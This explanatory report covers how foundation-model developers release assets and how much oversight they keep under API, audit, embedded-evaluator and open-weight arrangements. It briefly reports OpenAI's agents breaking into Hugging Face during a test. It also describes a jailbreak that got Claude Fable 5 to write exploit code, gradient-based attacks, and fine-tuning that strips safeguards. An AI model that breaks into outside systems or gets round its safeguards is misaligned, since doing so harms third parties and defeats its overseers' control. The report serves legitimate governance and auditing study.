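# Direct and Indirect Release Assets for Foundation Models: Using an Existing Model and Building a New One

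## What can a developer release, and what does each asset allow?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. In the broad sense, a developer releases a foundation model by making any asset connected with it available outside the developer's organisation. The asset may be the model itself, as a file or as a service that answers queries. It may also be something from the model's development, such as a technical paper, the training code or the text the model was trained on.

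*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a May 2022 Stanford University blog post by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, sorts these assets into two groups. Direct assets let outsiders use an existing model, while indirect assets help them understand how a model was made or build one themselves. This distinction follows fairly closely from how models are built and run.

### From data to weights to output

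A developer begins with data, which for a language model is mostly text from the web. The developer filters out harmful material, removes duplicates and splits the text into short units called tokens. The developer also chooses an architecture, which is the plan of the calculations that turn an input into an output, and hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. Hyperparameters include the number of layers, the batch size (how many examples the model processes between adjustments to it) and the learning rate (how big each adjustment is).

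Training fills in the weights, the numbers that the architecture leaves blank. They normally start out random. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the prediction was. The training program then works out a gradient for every weight, meaning the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts the weight the other way. In its simplest form the rule is:

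new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Training then moves to the next batch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which needs less computing, the developer then adjusts the same weights further, either by training on smaller datasets (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers.

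Inference is the running of the finished model. The weights now stay fixed. An input passes through the layers, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, and the last one yields probabilities for the next token. The two operations therefore have different ingredients:

- Training: data + architecture + hyperparameters + compute → weights
- Inference: weights + architecture + compute + an input → an output

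Compute here means processing capacity. Anyone who holds the weights can skip training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is harder to work back from the weights to how they were made, because they don't come with a list of the texts used in training. A second training run on the same recipe will ordinarily produce different weights, because it starts from different random numbers.

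### The Stanford list

Direct assets support inference, which uses an existing model, and indirect assets support training, which builds a new one. Liang and colleagues considered only research access, meaning the release of assets to outside researchers. They set aside user trials and product sales. Their larger aim was a review board that would advise developers on researchers' requests.

Direct assets include developer-mediated access, API access, and access to the weights. With developer-mediated access, the developer runs an evaluation for an outside researcher and returns the results. This saves the cost of maintaining a public service, but every request has to wait for a member of staff, which makes research that depends on quick back-and-forth impossible. API access lets outsiders send inputs to a model on the developer's servers and receive outputs. It is a form of structured access,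 which means controlled interaction that limits what users can do with a model or learn about it. Access to the weights allows deeper work, such as inventing new ways to fine-tune. Researchers don't necessarily have to download the weights, because the developer can host them on machines it controls and let researchers work there.

The four indirect assets are a paper that describes the model, the code for training and data processing, the training data, and compute for training new models. Compute fits this group slightly less well because it contains no information about any particular model. Liang and colleagues argued that publishing a paper is a form of release, and raised the possibility that a detailed enough paper might amount to releasing the model.

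In the spring of 2022, release practices differed by organisation. Google had published only a paper for PaLM, its largest model, and DeepMind only a paper for Gopher. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to the public through an API, and Microsoft gave API access to selected academics. EleutherAI (a decentralised research collective), Meta and the BigScience project led by Hugging Face favoured broadly open release. Of these, EleutherAI released the most kinds of asset, including model weights, code and a large text collection called the Pile.

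An organisation may now release different models in different ways. OpenAI sells API access, but in August 2025 it also released two open-weight models, whose weights the public can download. Some developers now release nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss team, provides its weights and its training and evaluation code under a permissive licence and identifies every training dataset, all of which are public. Users must accept a use policy before downloading the weights.

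In some fields, developers commonly release code without weights. Of the 89 models for satellite images and other geographical data reviewed in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), 26 came with source code only, so nobody outside could use them without repeating the pre-training. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 39% of papers in the same field released no weights, and about half of those (19% of all papers) offered code that a reader would have to use to train the model. Geospatial research is a small field, and its practices may not hold for language models.

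| Asset | What a holder can do at once | What the holder still lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-mediated access | Obtain results on chosen tests | Interaction with the model; any view of its inside | A developer runs a researcher's test set and returns the predictions |
| API access | Send inputs, read outputs, build applications | Weights; usually activations; control over changes to the model | GPT-3 in 2022 |
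| Weights | Run, inspect, fine-tune and copy the model, given suitable hardware | The training data and code, unless the developer adds them | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 |
| Paper | Learn the method, criticise it, plan a reproduction | The model; often code, data and compute | PaLM and Gopher in 2022 |
| Code | Read the exact procedure; train on other data | The original weights; often the data; compute | 26 of the 89 models in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* |
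| Training data | Search it for bias, private details or test questions | The model; the training procedure; compute | The Pile |
| Compute | Run or train whatever the holder already has the means to run or train | Everything else on this list | Cloud credits |

### Two researchers, four studies

Suppose researcher A has only an API key for a developer's model, and researcher B has only a paper that fully describes the model's data, architecture, hyperparameters and training.

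A can already test for bias by sending thousands of prompts that differ only in a name or a dialect and comparing the answers. Some APIs also return the probability of an output, which makes small differences easier to measure. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) classes this mode as "gray box". But A is testing everything behind the API, which may include content filters that distort the results (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025), and the provider may swap the model without notice before anyone can repeat the test. A also can't find out whether training amplified a bias that was already in the data, because a researcher needs the training data too for that (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). B can only read and critique the bias results that the developer chose to report.

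Neither can study the model's internal activations. A's key is for an ordinary API, which gives what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as black-box access: the user sees outputs but no weights, activations or intermediate computations. This restriction isn't technically necessary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces through which an approved evaluator could examine some of a model's internals while the weights stay with the developer.

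A would need the model's weights to test the new fine-tuning method. Several developers let customers fine-tune models through an API (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example), but the customer supplies the data and the developer trains the model with its own procedure. The customer can't substitute a different procedure, such as one that changes only certain weights by a new rule. B's paper doesn't help either. B could test the method on another model with public weights, but that doesn't require the paper.

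The last study is a data ablation, which tests what happens when some of the training data is left out. The simplest version is to train one model with the material and another without it, then compare them. A can't begin this study. B is closer, since the paper describes what to train and how, but B must still collect the data, write the code and pay for two training runs. Even the weights would be little use here, because there seems to be no trivial way to remove a piece of information from a model without retraining it (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*).

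With enough money, B could build a model of similar performance and run all four studies on it, but how useful the results are would depend on the study. B's own model may work well for an ablation or a fine-tuning method, since these concern how models of a certain type behave. A bias test usually concerns the particular model that people are using, so B's model would be less suitable because its weights are different.

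### The four powers of oversight

A's position has another side, which is what the developer can do about A. Oversight consists of four powers:

- **Observing use:** seeing who sends what to the model and what comes back.
- **Restricting use:** deciding who may use the model, how much and for what, for instance with age limits, caps on the number of requests, or filters.
- **Altering the model:** changing what every user gets from then on.
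- **Withdrawing access:** ending use, for one account or for everybody.

Liang and colleagues named monitoring and revocation as what an API makes possible. It is worth keeping all four apart, because a developer can have some without the others. Once the public has downloaded a set of weights, the developer sees nothing of their use by default and cannot recall the copies. Yet Kapoor and colleagues point out that many people run open-weight models through commercial hosting platforms, which know what they are hosting, so a developer might still arrange some monitoring with those companies. Altering is different again. The host of a closed model can give every user a repair at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and hope that people install it. (The same power is what may spoil A's attempt to repeat the bias test.)

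Compute is the only indirect asset over which the developer keeps much control after release. A company that lends cloud capacity can meter its use and cut off access, but it cannot do either with a paper it has published.

### Other ways of dividing the field

The asset list covers what to release. Liang and colleagues also ask to whom, when and how to release it. Others have categorized release differently.

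Sastry had argued against a plain choice between "release" and "not release" a few months earlier, in an October 2021 commentary published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Sastry described a large and little-explored space of designs, with examples that fall between the rows of the table above. One company's API returned text, while another's returned embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text and suit other uses. Vetted auditors might see the whole model, and researchers might submit analysis jobs remotely, as they do with health records. The commentary shows better than any of the later schemes that "API access" is whatever somebody decides to build. But a design space without fixed reference points is hard to use for comparing two actual models.

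*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases in six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (through an app or a website), API, downloadable and fully open. Placing systems from 2018 to 2022 on this gradient shows a trend that a list of assets would not. After OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, limited or closed access became more common for language models, especially powerful ones from large companies.

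The drawback of the gradient is that it puts several different things on one scale. A staged release is a timetable, and knowing that a release was staged tells us little about what outsiders have at the end of it. The gradient classes Gopher as fully closed, although DeepMind had published a paper on it, which counts as a release on the Stanford view. That classification is right about who could use Gopher in 2022, but it leaves out what a competitor could learn. Solaiman does discuss components separately, and lists training data among the means of analysing a model's risks, whereas the Stanford view places it among the means of building a model. A dataset serves both purposes, and Solaiman says that the categories overlap.

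The longest list came out of a February 2024 meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held with over 40 researchers and practitioners. In it, Basdevant and colleagues split "weights" into the base model's weights, intermediate checkpoints saved during training, versions adapted to a task, and compressed versions. Checkpoints let researchers study how a model changes as it learns, which the final weights cannot show. EleutherAI published 154 of them for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series. The list also splits code into types, including inference code, which the Stanford scheme leaves out because it counts only code for training and data processing as an asset. People need inference code to run downloaded weights, so if it counts as an asset, it belongs with the direct ones.

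Basdevant and colleagues also separate components from attributes such as the licence. This distinction explains some disagreements between other schemes. Solaiman classifies BLOOM, BigScience's model, as fully open, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it one step lower because its licence restricts use. Basdevant and colleagues intended their long list to be descriptive. It has no ranking, so readers cannot use it to tell which of two partial releases gives away more.

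Kapoor and colleagues instead call a model open if its weights are widely available, even if its code and data stay secret, and closed otherwise. They describe this division as "reductive, but useful". It is useful because it marks the point where the developer permanently gives up exclusive control, which a six-step gradient presents as one step among others. But it leaves out nearly everything involved in training. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), open weights from undisclosed data and private compute give others a model but not the capacity to produce one. The division is probably the right tool for questions about misuse of an existing model, but it is nearly useless for questions about who will be able to build the next one.

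All of these schemes record what a developer has made available. Solaiman and colleagues object that an available asset may still be out of reach, and they examine access under three headings: resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skill and documentation) and utility (whether the model does what the user needs, for instance in the user's language). Their best example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11 chips. Inputs of the maximum length need another 123 gigabytes of working memory, which raises the total to 12. At about $25,000 each, the price in early 2025, the chips cost $300,000, not including servers. Storing each weight in one byte reduces this to 8 chips and $200,000.

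Full fine-tuning of the same model takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or at least 41 such chips by the same arithmetic. These figures are at the high end, since renting is cheaper for occasional use and smaller models run on a single chip or even a personal computer. Still, someone who has the weights may be unable to use them without enough compute, which the Stanford list includes only as a means of building models.

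Cheaper models can also be hard to use. Of the 63 geospatial models in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* that came with weights, 19 had minimal setup guidance, and only six had a hosted API or a graphical interface.

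## What oversight does a developer keep when outsiders use its model?

A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines has all four powers of oversight. How strictly it can apply them to each researcher depends on whether the researcher reaches the model through an employee or through software.

### Asking the developer to run a test

Suppose researcher A from the previous section has no API key but wants to test a model for bias. A sends the developer a file of prompts with instructions for running them. An employee reads the request and, if they accept it, runs the prompts on the company's machines and sends back the answers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a similar case: DeepMind shared predictions about the COVID-19 virus from AlphaFold 2, its model of protein structure, without building an interface that biologists could query.

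This form of access leaves the developer with more control than any other. A person can review each request before it runs and each result before the researcher sees it. The developer can also refuse individual prompts, or withdraw access by not answering the researcher's next email.

The slow exchange is the biggest problem for A when an answer looks odd and A wants to try ten variations on the prompt to find out why. A also has to take the developer's word that the right version of the model ran with the right settings and that the results are complete. Because the developer runs the test, it always knows the questions. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

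Casper and colleagues describe a proposal to reduce the back-and-forth. Auditors would get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write and debug their tests there, and then submit the finished code to run on the real model. Surprises that appear only in the real model would still require another round, and A still couldn't confirm what ran.

### One prompt through an API

An API replaces the employee with software. Say A now has a key and sends a single prompt from the bias test.

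The developer's server checks the key, which belongs to an account. When A opened the account, the developer may have asked who A was and what A planned to do with the model. In the early days of GPT-3, according to Shevlane, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it banned (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). Identity checks help the developer restrict use. The later controls also depend on them, since a developer can't ban a user it can't tell apart from others.

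The server then compares the number of prompts A has sent with A's quota. Rate limits restrict use too, and they make it harder to copy a model by training another one on its outputs. But they also hinder honest research, as Charnock and colleagues point out, because an evaluator may not collect enough answers for a statistically significant result. To measure a rate of around 50% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, A needs about 9,600 answers (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01²), which takes ten days with a quota of 1,000 a day.

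Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters around Claude Fable 5, a model that the company released in June 2026. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check both the request and the model's output for harmful cybersecurity work. If a classifier flags either one, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because this makes it harder to get dangerous help by disguising a request. The filters both observe and restrict use. A's bias prompts would probably pass, but a software security researcher could have a fair amount of legitimate work blocked.

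Once the model has answered, the server can log the exchange. The developer can use the logs to observe how the model is used, including patterns that no single request shows. Shevlane imagines a company that has permission to build a chatbot for mathematics questions only. Its code puts each user's question into a template with examples of the model declining other topics. If the company later loosened the template to make a general chatbot, each prompt might look innocent, but the API's owner could in theory notice the change across many of them.

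If the developer finds in the log that a user has broken the rules, it can withdraw access by closing the account. It can also alter the model, though this power isn't visible at any step along this route. The developer can replace the model or retrain a filter between two of A's prompts, and A's code will run exactly as before.

### The case for structured access

Shevlane's argument for structured access starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool for anyone with the right computer. A developer that shares the weights can't limit people to the good uses. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Withholding the code blocked all uses of the model, good and bad, but users who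 found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

An API lets people use a model without giving them the information behind it. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer can cancel this access but cannot take back a published file. Shevlane's shorter blog post, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become clear, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that can still withdraw the model can avoid this dilemma. Users who could modify or rebuild the model could remove its restrictions, so Shevlane pairs controls on use with controls on modification and reproduction.

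Shevlane anticipates the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in decisions about access. Shevlane replies in part that open release doesn't distribute that power either, because it leaves each user free to use the model but gives them no say over how anybody else uses it. This seems right, though that freedom matters a lot to a researcher whom the developer would have turned away. Shevlane also replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, though in 2022 they mostly did not.

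### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Four years later, a government did intervene. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both, barring access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

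The official reason was national security, but Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Anthropic later said that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension can't have kept much from attackers, but Anthropic is not a neutral source on an order against its own product.

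The suspension was fast and complete, but it also cut off Americans, to whom the order didn't apply, because the identity checks couldn't sort users by nationality. To restore service, Anthropic used its power to alter what users get. It trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

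Shevlane hoped for outside rules, but Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) calls for action. Anthropic has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft standard would score jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work they take to use and how easy they are to find.

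### Why auditors want more than queries

A developer can monitor its users closely and still misjudge its own model, so outsiders also need a way to check it. Casper and colleagues argue that the black-box access an ordinary API provides is not enough for this. White-box access also lets outsiders inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can show that a model fails, but no finite number of them can guarantee, without further assumptions, that it never fails, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't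 do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers. The classifier could also fail because it is poor, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

White-box access also makes failures easier to find. Gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, can also show an auditor how small changes to the input would affect the chance of a forbidden answer. This works directly for images, but text is made of separate tokens, so researchers use the gradient to pick which tokens to swap. A researcher with only an API has to search by trial and error or develop attacks on an openly available model and try them on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from using gradient methods this way, but the approach can only find weaknesses that the two models share.

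An auditor who can fine-tune the model can look for abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. Fine-tuning the model in an audit gives some idea of what someone who stole the weights could do with it.

*Black-Box Access* has 21 named authors, three of them from Apollo Research, which evaluates models, so some had a professional interest in better access for auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice and that the method works whatever is inside the model. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Queries are enough to show that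 a product discriminates, since the examples are the proof, but they are weak evidence that a model lacks some dangerous ability, which is the claim developers most want an auditor to support.

Even white-box access doesn't show how the developer made the model. Casper and colleagues want auditors to also have what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the code, hyperparameters, training data, documentation and internal test results. Most of these are on the Stanford list of indirect assets. An auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group supplied the training feedback, for instance, knows which biases to test for first. But the assets that help an auditor check an existing model also help a competitor build a new one, so a developer that wants to keep them secret has a reason to withhold them from auditors.

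### Deeper access with the weights kept in place

Several researchers have looked for a compromise. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) describes a 2023 report by Bucknall and Trager that distinguished styles of access, including sampling from a model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites the same report for the criticism that existing APIs lack the depth and flexibility that much research needs.

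Casper and colleagues call an API "de facto white-box" if it lets approved researchers run almost any analysis without copying the weights. Shevlane suggests giving researchers special logins and access to checkpoints from earlier in training. However, some measurements reveal the weights. A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs x by a grid of weights W to get y = Wx, so someone who sees x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe, but that some readings containing no weights could let someone reconstruct them. They therefore want a procedure for settling a developer's objections to particular requests.

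A developer can also let auditors work without restrictions in a secure room at its offices, which reduces the risk that the weights leak. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts from about 80 countries. The developer's own staff may pose a greater risk to its secrets than visiting auditors do, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

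In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities. They tied the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit | Matching term in the EU code |
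|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as output probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

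"Best practice" is the lowest of the three because Charnock and colleagues matched the code's terms to what companies did at the time. They also count time as part of access. Even an evaluator with full access to the internals can't do much in a few days, and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

All of these levels concern tests of a model, and until recently outsiders often ran such tests only on the finished version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught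 it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, and outsiders cannot see those procedures through an API.

A researcher who sends in a request gets an answer to it. An evaluator who works inside the laboratory can read documents, watch training and talk to staff, and so may find a problem that nobody outside knew to ask about. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into the laboratories with this kind of access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

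On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. METR is the only evaluator on these terms so far. Evaluators on a middle tier get less information but can still publish without approval, while those on the lowest tier, such as the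 biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are more limited:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
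- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors can see much that no API user can. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The restrictions are mostly on access to people. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother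 Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

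In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, because the main reason to embed evaluators was to let them hear about problems that the company has missed or would rather not discuss, and they are less likely to do so if they may talk only to approved staff.

The length of these visits is an improvement, though. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing key details.

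### Who decides which researchers get in?

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside access to leading models was still at the developer's discretion in January 2026. The embedded evaluators are also there by invitation. This gives both sides a conflict of interest, because a company has a reason to invite evaluators whose findings it can accept, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient.

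Financial ties can make the conflict worse. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. Accenture may well be too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already sets independence rules for US financial auditing, and Casper and colleagues suggest it as a model.

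In 2022, Liang and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, a review board. A developer would post a call for proposals, naming the models on offer and the research it considered most urgent. Researchers would reply with two or three pages on their study's aims, the type of access and amount of compute they needed, and the ethical and security risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review each proposal. The board would then recommend approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer would make the final decision. Liang and colleagues expected norms for release to emerge gradually from many such decisions.

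The developer would thus have set the agenda, sat among the reviewers and kept a veto. The main check on it would have been publicity, since the wider community would know when it had overruled the board. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI relies on a similar check. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Such publicity works only if somebody outside cares enough to make a refusal harm the developer. Shevlane's suggestion of having a neutral third party decide on access would remove the veto, which makes developers less likely to accept it.

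The agreements of 2026 differ from the board's approach. Anthropic and OpenAI each picked their own evaluators, and the terms vary from one evaluator to the next. The agreements do little for someone like researcher A, who has a question about bias but no organisation's backing. Some access programmes have been open to individual researchers. In 2022, the one for Meta's language model OPT-175B took applicants from universities, government and civil society. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the question of how such programmes can avoid favouring institutions that are already well placed. The board would have had the same problem, but A could at least have applied to it.

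## What changes when the weights can be downloaded?

Researcher A, who works independently, would not need anyone's approval to study an open-weight model. They could download the weights, disconnect the computer from the internet and run the bias test as often as the hardware allowed, and the developer would never know. This is possible because the developer has given up most of its oversight.

### The four powers once copies exist

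The developer can no longer directly see how people use the model. It may still be able to arrange some monitoring with platforms that specialise in hosting models. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that people also run open-weight models on general cloud services and on their own machines. Monitoring is harder to arrange with a general cloud service, and a private machine has no outside host that could do it. Anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can use a private machine, so monitoring on the platforms would mostly catch people who hadn't tried to avoid it.

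According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic was able to discover people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" partly because the company oversees the system Claude runs on. Anthropic banned the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer would have had no usage logs to check or accounts to ban.

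Restrictions on use are also harder to enforce once the weights can be downloaded. A downloaded model has no quota and doesn't include any filters that ran on the developer's servers. Users can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the weights.

When the weights can be downloaded, users can alter the model themselves and don't have to install the developer's fixes. Kapoor and colleagues see users' ability to alter the model as a benefit, because the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for every hospital, school and newspaper that uses it, while people who hold the weights can decide differently for their own purposes. The developer also loses a source of improvements, since it generally can't see the feedback and conversations that developers of closed models learn from.

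Withdrawing a model mostly fails once people have downloaded its weights. The developer can ask the sites that distribute the weights to take them down, but it cannot revoke existing copies, and users can keep sharing them through peer-to-peer networks. The US government's order of June 2026 ended all public use of Claude Fable 5 because every query went through Anthropic. The same order against an open-weight model would have closed the developer's own service, and perhaps the official download page, but every existing copy would still have worked.

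A developer can release a model's weights at any time but cannot take them back once others have downloaded them, which is a reason to start with an API when in doubt. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, first offered Kimi K3 through its apps and API in July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, less than two weeks later. But the reason it gave in *Kimi K3* (2026) was technical, that it wanted time to prepare the companies that would host the model.

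### What licences and gated downloads can still do

A gated download makes people identify themselves or accept terms before they get the file. Meta offered the LLaMA 1 weights this way to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies soon spread to people it had not approved. Kapoor and colleagues take the case as a sign that restrictions on users are hard to enforce, and that gated weights may in effect be public. A gate probably still deters casual users, and it gives the developer a list of the people who got the weights directly, though any one of them can share the weights with everyone else.

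A licence lasts longer than a gate, because its terms apply to a copy wherever it ends up. Its weakness is that the developer has to find out about a breach and then go to court, so it works best against companies that are large and easy to find. Moonshot seems to have written the Kimi K3 licence with such companies in mind. The text, which accompanies the weights in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model free of charge, with two main conditions:

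- A business that gives others access to language models, for instance through an API, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally, or to anyone who uses it through Moonshot's own products or certified partners. Willison (2026) notes that the licence for the previous model, Kimi K2, added only the requirement to show the name, so the condition on hosting companies is new.

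These terms protect Moonshot's income. Apart from a general duty to obey the law, the licence does not forbid any particular use, and a criminal would ignore it anyway. Moonshot could regain some oversight through its agreements with large hosts by asking them to monitor their customers or turn some away, which the licence itself doesn't require.

### Running Kimi K3

Permission to use Kimi K3 is of little help to someone whose hardware can't load it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The table gives the smallest number of chips whose combined memory would hold them, for 80-gigabyte chips such as the Nvidia H100 and for AMD's MI355X, which has 288 gibibytes (about 309 gigabytes).

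| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | 80 GB chips | MI355X chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 70 | 19 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 35 | 10 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 18 | 5 |
| As released | 1.56 TB | 20 | 6 |

Moonshot released the model with most of its weights at 4 bits. The file is larger than 1.4 terabytes because it also includes the scaling factors those weights need and keeps some other weights at 16 bits.

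Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its weights belong to separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them, in this case 16 of 896. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model uses 104 billion parameters for each token, or about 4% of the total. This saves much computation but no memory, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them must be ready.

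AMD (2026) loaded the model on one server with eight MI355X chips and tested it on 1,319 mathematics problems. AMD sells the chips, but its claims are modest. It limited the text to about 16,000 tokens, although the model can take a million, and made no claim about speed. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for production use.

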